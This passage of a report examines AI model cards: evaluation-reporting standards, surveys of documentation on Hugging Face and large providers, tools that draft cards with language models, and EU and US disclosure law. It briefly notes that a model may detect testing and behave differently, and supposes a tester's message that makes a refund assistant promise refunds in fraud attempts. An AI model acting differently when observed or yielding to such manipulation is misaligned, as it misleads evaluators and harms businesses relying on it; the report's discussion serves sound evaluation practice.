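- the scores, with their uncertainty and the number of runs
- the performance of people or another suitable comparison
- the conclusions, including what evidence would prove them wrong

Customers need to read the entry on safeguards carefully. Tests for dangerous capabilities may run without safeguards, as some of Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 4.7, but the retailer needs results with them on. A provider that doesn't say whether safeguards were on can make a model look safer to regulators or more helpful to customers than it is.

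Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed of their time, and the companies had written them before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or partly by at least one report. No report met any of the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing the prompting methods in full and stating what would prove the conclusions wrong. Anthropic, for example, reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing what any of them looked like.

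The companies could fix some of this by copying one another. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals. The ratings involved judgement, but the researchers discussed their disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment before finalising them.

STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, so a provider could meet every criterion by thoroughly documenting a useless test. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) focus instead on the circumstances of the test. They want evaluators to report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the provider chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also want evaluators to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

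Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (thoroughly reported) on each point. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. The retailer would therefore learn which test someone ran but rarely how much time that person had to run it.

They also scored two model cards and the research papers on the same models. The Llama 3 card averaged 0.78 and its paper 1.11, while the Gemma 2 card averaged 0.56 and its paper 0.67. Two pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but an engineer who doubts a score reported on a card should check whether a longer paper explains it.

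### Free Systems' trading cards

Better reporting by each company wouldn't necessarily make the reports comparable. Campsie and colleagues, who write for the publication Free Systems, ran into this problem in September 2026 when they tried to reduce about 476,000 words of documentation for frontier models to something the size of a Pokémon card. Laboratories often ran different tests, and even when two reported the same benchmark, they might have used different tools, levels of reasoning effort or subsets of the tasks. On several older benchmarks, the leading models all scored so close to the maximum that small differences meant little.

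The Free Systems website has cards for 28 models from nine laboratories. The one for GPT-6 Astra gives a capability score of 99 and notes that its tests on business processes "still leave substantial work unfinished". The retailer would find that note more useful than the score, because it describes a weakness in work somewhat like the retailer's own. The format also makes it easy to see where a laboratory has reported nothing.

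But a summary can't make two results comparable if the laboratories obtained them under different conditions. Campsie and colleagues accept that laboratories sometimes need new tests because the old ones have become too easy. The best compromise is probably for providers to run a few shared tests with fixed settings and add any others they like. The retailer could then compare its three models on the shared tests and use the rest to learn more about each one.

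### Providers' reasons for withholding results

One reasonable argument providers have for publishing less is that candour attracts criticism and lawsuits. OpenAI's card for its image classifier made the company look worse than competitors that had published nothing, and a lawyer could quote a stated limitation as proof that a provider knew about a fault.

Impressive claims also carry legal risk. The authorities pursued Workado and Pieces over such claims, not over admitted weaknesses. Two cases can't show that candour is safe, but a vague card is not a reliable defence either. Companies disclose a great deal when leaving something out could get them sued. Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 share sale has more than 90 pages of risk factors. Ball (2026), in *This Week In AI Docs*, chose six of those disclosures and checked whether the same facts appeared on pages that Claude's users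 would see.

Ball gave two points if users were told the same specific fact as in the prospectus, one if they were told a weaker version or the fact was available only on a research page, and none if it appeared only in the prospectus. Anthropic scored 6 out of 12. Users got the full warning that Claude can give false answers, but the admission that minors had got past the company's age checks appeared only in the prospectus. Ball chose the disclosures and scored them alone, so the total doesn't mean much. But the example suggests that a company's lawyers can approve a frank sentence when the law gives them a reason to. Legal duties to document models could give them a similar reason to be frank with customers.

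Providers' fear of looking worse than competitors is harder to dismiss. A provider that publishes an 81% score in Polish may lose the retailer to one that never tested Polish. A shared template helps because the retailer can see that the competitor left the Polish field blank, and can treat that as a missing result rather than a good one.

Another argument for withholding details is that rivals can learn from them. Mitchell and colleagues accepted this for training methods and did not expect companies to reveal proprietary techniques. But a competitor gains almost nothing from learning that a provider ran each question five times or tested the October snapshot. Prompting methods and test questions are more valuable. If a provider publishes a private test, other companies may train on it, making it much less useful as a measure. Reed and colleagues propose publishing a single sample question,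 which would show the retailer how hard the test is while keeping the rest private.

The strongest argument for withholding results is that some are dangerous to publish. A detailed account of the steps in making a pathogen that a model can help with would be useful to people trying to make one. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that providers leave out such details, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. Staufer and colleagues suggest ordinary redaction, which at least shows readers that something is missing.

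This argument applies to only a small part of the information a customer wants. Disclosing that a model confuses returns with refunds in Polish doesn't help anyone do harm. If testers found a message that made the assistant promise refunds to anyone, the provider should keep the wording private. It could still report that 12 of 400 fraud attempts succeeded, so that the retailer knows to keep staff in charge of approving refunds.

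Haste probably also explains some of the omissions. McCaslin and colleagues note that teams often test models under intense time pressure before a launch, which makes mistakes more likely. They offer a three-page template to speed up the reporting. A provider that records its settings while running the tests would already have most of the template filled in.

### What outside evaluators can add

Outside evaluators can run tests that the provider would rather avoid and publish the results. LMArena showed how the public version of Maverick performed, and SecureBio showed that o3 had improved on o1. Outside evaluators can also confirm details that a provider can't safely publish, as McCaslin and colleagues propose.

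Outside evaluators can't test a model well without enough access. An evaluator who gets the model two days before launch, with the safeguards on and no view of its reasoning, may miss problems that the provider's own staff would find. Some providers' terms of service also restrict independent benchmarking. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, the results may not match what customers see, no matter who runs the test.

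Outside evaluators can also have conflicts of interest, since a firm that depends on a provider for access or payment may hesitate to publish a harsh report. In Staufer and colleagues' sample, all seven reports from outside bodies (Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute) scored zero for reporting how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only three reports scored any points in that category, and all three came from developers. The zeros don't show that anyone influenced the results, but readers can't rule it out. A card that quotes an outside evaluation should state who paid for it and whether the provider could block or edit the report.

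LMArena's experience with Maverick also shows that a score from an independent site can mislead if the provider chooses what to submit. The retailer should check an outside result for the same details it would look for in the provider's own results, starting with the exact version.

Even an excellent outside evaluation is unlikely to cover the retailer's refund policy, so the retailer still needs to run its own tests. If the model does much worse in those tests than the card suggests, the retailer should ask for the prompts and settings behind the published score. If the provider can't supply them, the retailer should rely on its own results.

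## What published cards contain and whether customers use them

A template helps the retailer only if providers fill it in. Several research groups have counted how often they do, mostly on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model with a card. There is much less research on what customers do with the cards.

### Cards on Hugging Face

The largest survey is now mainly of historical interest. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on October 1, 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. About 43% of the models (32,111) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used a program that identified the cards' sections by keywords.

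| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Many completed sections contained little a customer could use. The program found performance results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, though it probably missed some. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer such as "not intended for production". The average card was 191 words long.

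More recent surveys are much smaller. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) read 100 Hugging Face cards and rated each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards at least mentioned the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. Roughly 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses. Many cards mentioned limitations, but few discussed them in depth. The researchers wanted a variety of model types and sizes but didn't explain how they picked individual cards, so these percentages may not hold for the whole site.

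In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ten cards with 43 requirements drawn mostly from AI ethics guidelines. They picked five cards at random from those earlier studies had praised and five from models popular in early 2025. Almost all ten stated the intended uses, but fewer gave limitations or inappropriate uses. None explained the trade-offs its developers had made, such as accepting lower accuracy for better privacy.

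Even long cards for popular models often omit out-of-scope uses. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* sorted the text of 48 such cards, each with at least 1,000 words of description, into a standard template. All 48 had something under intended uses and 45 described the training data, but 19 had nothing on out-of-scope uses. Forty-five included some kind of caveat, but only four gave results for combinations of factors.

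Developers on Hugging Face document how they built a model more readily than where it fails. One likely reason is that they already have the training details when they finish the model, but need further tests to describe its limitations usefully. According to Liang and colleagues, Hugging Face's user study found that limitations and uses were the hardest sections to write.

### What large companies disclose

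The retailer is more likely to buy from a large company than from a hobbyist on Hugging Face. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information about their main models and business practices. It counted anything the companies had published, as well as reports that seven of them wrote for the index. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

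The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because only nine of the 100 items stayed the same and the researchers made some of the others stricter. Companies did disclose less in some cases. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it had used for training, but did not in 2025.

These companies are most secretive about how they build their models, which reverses part of the Hugging Face pattern. On average, they earned 15% of the available points for describing the properties of their training data and 26% for computing resources. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits and competition discourage disclosure.

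However, while 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities at release, only four published tests of its risks, a category that included limitations in this edition. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help sell a model, while evidence of risks could encourage lawsuits.

Selling to businesses doesn't seem to prevent a company from being open. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers, though another company declined to take part because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for such firms. All three also wrote their own reports, and scores rose by almost ten points on average while companies discussed their first results with the researchers. The index therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into answering, and customers who read only the model card may find less information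 than the score would lead them to expect.

### Why the figures for exclusions differ

Depending on the survey, anywhere from 8% to 100% of providers seem to state what their models are not for. The researchers counted different things:

| Source | What they examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Completed "uses" sections in 2022 | Sentences about misuse or unsuitable uses | 8.1% |
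| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards of various kinds | Any mention of out-of-scope uses | Roughly 60% |
| *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* | 48 long cards for popular models | Any text that fitted the out-of-scope field | 60% |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies | Prohibited uses in a usage policy | 100% |

The 8.1% figure is a share of completed sections, not of all cards, and it leaves out exclusions that developers put under limitations instead of uses. The two figures of about 60% agree only by coincidence, since one comes from a mixed group of cards and the other from long cards for popular models. The 100% figure covers uses that the companies forbid, which may be unrelated to what their models do badly.

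These surveys therefore don't show that exclusions became seven times as common between 2022 and 2025. Measuring a trend would require applying one definition to random samples from both years. A count of exclusions that come with a reason would be more useful to the retailer, but none of these surveys included one.

### The download experiment

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card makes a model more popular. They chose 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, all of which had either no card or a card of 100 words or fewer. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

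The team added 26 of the cards in the week of November 7, 2022, and the other 16 a week later. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change. To stop the most popular models from dominating the result, they divided each model's downloads by its earlier average.

The estimated effect is the change in downloads for models with new cards minus the change for the controls, which removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general rise in traffic. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the controls, so the estimated effect was about −0.2 percentage points, or practically zero. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for models with new cards (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the controls showed no clear change.

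Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving (November 24) fell within the three weeks after both uploads, and the control models were measured over the same holiday. Across all 42 models, the average rise was about 12%, before adjusting for the controls. The experiment gives some reason to think that cards attract users, but it doesn't establish this, because only one of the two batches showed an effect.

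Even a reliable rise in downloads wouldn't show that people chose suitable models. A developer may download a model, find that it can't handle Polish and delete it. Good cards would also reduce downloads of some models, because they would deter people whose needs those models don't meet. The smile detector's card, for example, should deter the firm making a photo app for retirement homes.

A more informative experiment would give engineers a job and a shortlist of models, only one of which suits the job. The researchers could compare how many engineers chose that model with and without the cards. They could also record how long each choice took, because a card that helps engineers reach the same decision in half the time is still useful.

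### How people read and write cards

Most of the other studies rely on interviews or small groups. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* describes several of them, including one in which Nunes and colleagues found that developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. Developers may therefore have considered problems that their cards leave out.

Crisan and colleagues studied interactive model cards, which let readers explore the documentation and try the model. They asked ten specialists in machine learning and AI to think aloud while examining the design, then built a prototype and tested it against an ordinary card with 20 analysts who were not specialists. Sessions like these can reveal where readers get stuck, but 20 people are too few to show whether interactive cards lead to better choices.

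An interactive card would let the retailer type "wheres my stuff" and see the model's answer, but it could also give false confidence. A model that answers 81% of Polish questions correctly will get all five of five independent questions right about one time in three, and a manager who saw five good answers might stop testing. The card should therefore display the full Polish test result beside the box where readers type their questions.

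Even experts misread documentation, as happened with `claude-sonnet-4-6`. A provider could catch such misreadings before publication by asking five outside engineers factual questions about the draft, such as whether the model name is fixed. If two of them got a question wrong, the provider would need to rewrite the relevant sentence.

### Short cards over long reports

Model cards can be too short or too long for customers. The average Hugging Face card in 2022 had space for very little information, while a system card of 30,700 words takes about two hours to read at 250 words a minute. The retailer would need about six hours to read cards of that length for the three models on its shortlist.

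A provider can put a short card on top of a long report. The trading cards from Free Systems are an extreme example. The GPT-6 Astra card is labeled "28k words", apparently the length of the document it condenses. Readers can compare it with another model's card.

A card for customers should be less drastic and could fill a page or two, with each statement linked to the part of the report that supports it. For example, the line "81% correct in Polish" would link to the questions, settings and interval behind the figure. The provider should write the card and the report together, because someone who summarises the report later may drop a condition without realising it matters.

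### Fields that software can read

Customers also have trouble finding the same information in different cards. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 section names in the 100 cards they studied. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different names, evaluation under 52 and training under 38.

They recommend that all developers of high-impact models complete the same 20 to 30 core fields and publish them in JSON, a text format that software can read easily. An exclusion might look like this, using invented figures:

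```json
{
  "model": "example-2-2026-10-01",
  "excluded_use": "calculating refunds on discounted orders",
  "reason": "tested and failed",
  "correct": 362,
  "total": 400
}
```

The retailer's software could search hundreds of such files for models with a Polish result above 90%, and list separately the models with no Polish result. It could also alert the engineers when a provider added an exclusion. None of this would work if one provider wrote "refund calculation" and another "post-purchase adjustments", so providers would have to agree on names for common tasks as well as for the fields.

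Software can check whether a field contains text more easily than it can judge the text's quality. Mamirov and colleagues tried to automate that judgment by having three language models rate documentation that a search tool had found. They rated documentation for 50 models for less than $3 in total.

The price is impressive, but the scores depend heavily on how the researchers weighted each topic. xAI scored about 80%, compared with 14 out of 100 in the transparency index. The two projects covered different xAI models, and the cheaper one gave 45% of its weight to safety tests and critical risks, such as help with cyberattacks, and only 3% to out-of-scope uses. A retailer choosing a provider by total score would mostly be relying on information it didn't need.

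### Prompts in the writing tool

Developers might document failures more often if their tools prompted them to. Liang and colleagues found some evidence for this in the section developers filled in least often, environmental impact. Of the 639 cards with that section, 542 (85%) had text that came from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build models and write part of the card.

Hugging Face also offers a form for writing cards, so developers don't need to know the formatting language cards use. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* introduces DocML, a tool that helps data scientists write cards in the notebooks where they develop their models.

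A tool can record carbon emissions automatically, but it can't report results for a test nobody ran, such as one in Polish. If it offers ready-made text instead, developers may accept it as is, and copied paragraphs already fill most of the risk sections on Hugging Face. A better prompt would ask a specific question, such as "Which test did this model do worst on, and what was the score?" If the developer skips the question, the tool should print "Not tested" or "Not stated" on the card instead of hiding the field.

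### Cards drafted by language models

Writing cards for the 42,859 models that had none in October 2022 would have taken one person about 28,600 hours, or 14 years of full-time work, at 40 minutes per card. The site has since grown to more than 940,000 models, so having a language model write the cards is appealing. The August 2026 study *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* tried this in two ways, using the 48 long cards described earlier.

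The first tool, MCTidy, only rearranged existing cards to fit a standard template. It kept 93.8% of the information in a typical card, but just 47.9% in the worst case. It often dropped practical advice, such as a tip to add commas where a speech model should pause.

MCTidy also invented or expanded the list of intended users in 15 of the 48 cards, typically with a phrase like "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators". An engineer at the retailer could take "businesses" to mean that the developer intended the model for shops like theirs. The tool's instructions explicitly prohibited new content, so a firmer instruction may not prevent this.

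The second tool, MCGenie, had a harder task because the researchers removed the original cards. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new ones from the other files published with each model, including the research paper if there was one. If the files didn't contain enough for a field, MCGenie was supposed to write "Insufficient information". The drafts left some important fields empty more often than the originals did.

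| Field | Empty in the 48 original cards | Empty in the 48 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 0 | 0 |
| Out-of-scope uses | 19 | 16 |
| How to use the model | 0 | 9 |
| Performance measures | 7 | 15 |
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |

The research papers made a large difference. When the researchers withheld the papers for the 26 models that had one, 19 of the new drafts had nothing on out-of-scope uses and 14 had no caveats. Language models can find and rephrase a written warning, but they can't tell from a model's configuration files how it fails.

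The study's drafts averaged about 0.9 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals, but this score may overstate their accuracy. A card that gives a refund period of 14 days can score as very similar to one that gives 30, and fields that were empty in both versions also tended to score highly.

A separate check found no factual errors in 26 of the 48 drafts and one to three faulty sections in each of the other 22. Language models did the checking, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the drafts. They compared each draft with the files it cited, so a draft could pass by accurately repeating a mistake in a file. The researchers didn't verify the reported errors by hand.

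A provider could still save time by using such a tool to fill in the version, licence and training details. For the limitations, it should supply its test results and have someone who ran the tests check every sentence. That person should look especially closely at the intended users, which MCTidy sometimes invented, and the caveats, which MCGenie left empty in a quarter of its drafts. The provider can also use the drafts' empty fields to see what it has yet to write down.

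### Starting with the reader

None of these tools can determine what belongs on the card. Allison-Hope and Wallace argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026) that a company should first identify who will read a report and what decision they need to make, then include any information whose omission could reasonably change that decision. They note that benchmark results may help customers and researchers but mean little to investors or policymakers, so a single report can't satisfy everyone.

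Wallace and Allison-Hope are writing mainly about company reports, often for investors. Both have a stake in the subject, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has published draft recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope advises it as a consultant. Their test of whether information could change a decision still works well for model cards. The failed Polish test could change the retailer's decision, so it belongs on the first page. The amount of electricity used in training probably wouldn't, so it can go in the longer report.

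A card written for one audience can be less useful to another. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Huang, Brooks and Mace, 2024) describes a language model in everyday words and mentions that the model's training data came from the internet before December 2023. Huang, Brooks and Mace accept that this description would be too simple for AI researchers, but think it gives policymakers enough to ask follow-up questions.

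Providers may use assumptions about their audience as an excuse to omit problems. A company could leave out errors in Vietnamese because it decides that customers don't care about them, but customers can hardly ask about a problem they have never heard of. Some fields, including failed tests and major uses that nobody has tested, should therefore be compulsory whatever the provider believes about its readers.

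The provider can learn the rest by asking its customers. It could ask ten firms that recently built on the model what they had to find out for themselves and what they wish they had known before they started. If six of them had spent a week testing the model in languages other than English, the provider would know to cover those languages in the next card.

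## What the law requires a card to say

The law already requires some fields of a card, and which ones depends on where the customer is, how large the provider is and what the finished product does. As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States guarantees the retailer all four things it wants to know: which model it is getting, what the model is for, what it is not for and how it fails.

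### What counts as the intended purpose

The EU's AI Act bases many of its duties on a system's "intended purpose", so this phrase has more legal weight than a loose statement of intended use. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. Evidence of that purpose includes the instructions, the technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements".

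Sales material therefore counts towards the intended purpose. Suppose a software firm's card says that its office assistant is not for recruitment, but its website shows a manager using the assistant to rank job applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use under the Act, and a regulator could treat it as part of the intended purpose because of the website, despite what the card says, so whoever writes the card also needs to read the sales material.

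The definition covers AI systems, such as chatbots, rather than the models inside them. It is hard to apply to a chatbot that can do almost anything. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes two readings. Under the first, a provider doesn't intend a use merely by failing to prevent it, so most of the responsibility should pass to the customer who chooses that use, unless the provider's documents refer directly to a high-risk use. Under the second, a provider that includes a high-risk application in its acceptable-use policy has knowingly accepted it as a function of the system.

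Both readings give a cautious provider a reason to write less about particular uses, which is bad for customers. A clear exclusion is safer for the provider. Under Article 25, a firm that turns someone else's general system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider must normally help by supplying information. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer planning a hiring tool should check for such an exclusion before writing any code.

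### Instructions for high-risk systems

The closest thing in EU law to a full customer's card is the set of instructions that must come with a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, they must cover:

- the intended purpose
- the accuracy that the provider found in testing and that customers can expect, with the measures used and anything known to affect it
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse
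- performance for particular groups of people, "when appropriate"
- the human oversight that the system needs
- its expected lifetime, maintenance and software updates

Foreseeable misuse means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A provider that expects busy staff to skip the approval step should therefore describe what could go wrong if they do.

The retailer's refund assistant is not high-risk. A system that decided which shoppers could pay in instalments probably would be, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness. Its vendor would have to state how accurate the system was and what could make it less accurate. But Article 13 doesn't require the vendor to state the exact version tested, the number of test cases or a margin of error.

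These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety laws, such as those on lifts or toys.

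A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design doesn't change. A firm that buys a hiring tool this month can't demand Article 13 instructions, and it may never be able to if the vendor doesn't significantly change the design. To get the same information, the firm would have to write the list into its contract.

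### What model providers owe the firms that build on them

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring older models into line. That grace period does not cover the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, which is dated five days after the duties took effect.

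The European Commission's *Article 53* page describes two sets of documents. The first, which includes the results of the provider's evaluations, goes to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for AI) and national authorities if they ask for it. The second goes to firms that intend to build the model into their own systems, and must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

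The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents of the second set. They include the tasks the model is for, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable-use policy, the release date, the licence and the maximum size of inputs and outputs. The list also includes "the versions of relevant software", but not the version of the model or any test results.

A provider could complete every item on that list without mentioning that its model had failed in Polish. It might still break the law, because the Act also imposes a general duty to explain limitations. But the retailer would have trouble proving that a warning was too vague, since the Act sets no standard for how precise the explanation must be.

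The retailer has a right to these documents if it builds the assistant itself. If it buys a finished assistant from another firm, the documents go to that firm, and the retailer depends on what the firm passes on. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets if they publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones.

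### The Model Documentation Form

Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both had to show in another way that they met the documentation rules.

The code includes a form with a column of boxes for each kind of recipient. These entries matter most to a customer:

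| Entry | What the provider writes | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | A unique identifier, and the names of the public versions covered | Customers and regulators |
| Model authenticity | Evidence of origin, such as a hash of the files or the web address of a service | Regulators only |
| Acceptable use policy | A link or a copy, or a statement that none exists | Customers and regulators |
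| Intended uses | Either the intended uses or the restricted and prohibited ones, in about 200 words | Customers and regulators |
| Type of system | Systems that the model can go into, or should not | Customers and regulators |

The form's example of a unique identifier is "Llama 3.1-405B", which gives the family and size but no dated snapshot. A careful provider will list every snapshot under the version names, and the retailer should check that its own identifier is among them.

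The authenticity entry goes to too few people. Someone who downloads a model could use the hash to check the files within minutes, but the form doesn't list them among the entry's recipients. Customers of a hosted model lose less by not receiving the entry, because a web address shows where their requests go but not which weights process them.

The word "either" considerably weakens the entry for intended uses, because a provider can list the uses it prohibits without describing what the model is good for. The provider can also write "N/A" if the licence makes both descriptions impossible.

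The full *Model Documentation Form* has no entry for limitations or test results, though it has one for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours.

The commitments around the form are more useful to the retailer than the form itself. In the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories promise to update the documentation when they release new versions of a model and to keep the old documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. They also promise to answer customers' requests for further information, normally within 14 days, if the customer needs it to understand limitations that matter for its own system. The retailer could write:

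> We are building an assistant that answers shoppers' questions about refunds, in English and Polish, using `example-2-2026-10-01`. Have you tested this snapshot in Polish? If so, what was the result, and how many questions did you use? Do you know of any failures when it answers from a written policy?

The provider can withhold trade secrets, and the commitment doesn't require it to run new tests. Even so, "We haven't tested it" would be a valuable reply. The main drawback is that recipients must keep the information confidential, so the next shop with Polish customers has to send the same letter. The code encourages providers to publish their answers but doesn't require it.

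### California and New York

California's law does more to make information public but requires less detail. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, the developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer can put all this in a model card or system card.

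Anyone can read these reports, so the retailer can compare its shortlist before contacting a provider. The languages entry would show whether each company claims its model supports Polish, but not how well the model writes it. The report also doesn't have to name a snapshot.

The law also leaves the quality of each entry to the developer. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill called it "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Google DeepMind's one-sentence statement for Gemini 3.5 Flash would probably satisfy the requirement to list intended uses.

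Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the part that outside evaluators played. The ban on false or misleading statements also focuses on catastrophic risk. A developer that lied about this risk could face a civil penalty, which the state's Attorney General enforces, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). If it exaggerated its model's accuracy on refund questions, the authorities would need ordinary consumer-protection law, as they did with Workado and Pieces. Smaller developers' models may fall outside SB 53 altogether. In the act's findings (California, 2025), the legislature accepts that such models may need further legislation, but again because of catastrophic risk.

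New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it concerns severe harm from frontier models and was not designed to help a shop choose a support model. The state agreed to amend the act to follow California's law closely, so a card that satisfies California should need few changes for New York.

### The federal rule on health software

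The most detailed card requirement in American law is about to end. It came from ONC, the federal office that certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. When ONC finalised the rule in 2023, Healthcare Dive reported that it would let users of predictive tools see how to use them, their known risks and their inappropriate uses.

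From January 2025, a developer whose certified software included such a tool had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists attributes covering who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks and limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining it. Another attribute, "cautioned out-of-scope use", covered the tasks, situations or patients for which the developer advised against using the tool. A developer that had tested a sepsis alert only on adults, for example, might advise against using it for children.

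In December 2025 the office proposed a rule, known as HTI-5, that would "fully remove" these requirements, which it called the AI model card. The official summary, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, presents the changes as a way to cut burden and cost. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

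The final rule came out on October 26, 2026. The office had wanted to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14, which Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, described as a significantly scaled-back approach. The rule still eliminates the model card requirement, as Pennic (2026) confirms in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

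Most of the final rule takes effect 60 days after publication, and a few amendments take effect on January 1, 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The rule was published on October 28, so the 60 days end on December 27. The old requirement is still formally in force in early December, but a hospital choosing a tool for next year shouldn't rely on it.

### The duties side by side

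The table compares these rules with the four fields of a customer's card and shows who receives each disclosure. "Customers" means firms that build on the model or, for high-risk systems and health software, firms that use the finished system.

| Rule and its status in December 2026 | Identity | Intended use | Exclusions | Tested limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, high-risk systems; starts December 2027 or August 2028 | Customers: provider's name, but no exact version | Customers | Customers: risks from foreseeable misuse | Customers: tested accuracy, by group when appropriate |
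| Article 53 and Annex XII, general-purpose models; in force | Customers: release date, but no model version | Customers: tasks and types of system | Customers: acceptable-use policy | Customers: an understanding of limitations. Regulators on request: evaluation results |
| Code of Practice; voluntary, in use | Customers and regulators: version names. Regulators only: proof of authenticity | Customers and regulators, unless the provider lists restrictions instead | Customers and regulators: acceptable-use policy | Customers: further information on request |
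| California's SB 53, frontier models; in force | Public: release date | Public | Public: general restrictions | Public: catastrophic risks only, from large developers |
| Federal health-software rule; about to end | Customers: who built and funded the tool | Customers: use and population | Customers: cautioned uses | Customers: validation and performance |

The last column is the weakest for the retailer. Neither of the two rules that would give a customer measured performance covers a refund assistant, and one hasn't started while the other is ending. Under the law now in force, evaluation results go to regulators, who don't have to decide whether shoppers can rely on the assistant's answers.

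### When a warning protects the provider

Disclosure laws tell a provider what to write. Liability law determines what the writing is worth after something goes wrong.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which each member state must write into its own law, treats software as a product. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. A person who suffers injury, property damage or the loss of personal data because of a defect can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product, so the company that supplied the model may also face a claim.

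A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider its instructions and warnings in deciding this. Suppose the card for a robotics model warns that the model often fails to detect glass doors, and advises builders to add a separate distance sensor. A firm that ignores the advice and sells a household robot without the sensor will find it hard to blame the model's provider when the robot breaks a door and the glass cuts someone. The provider described a specific danger and a practical way to avoid it, and the warning reached the people who could act on it.

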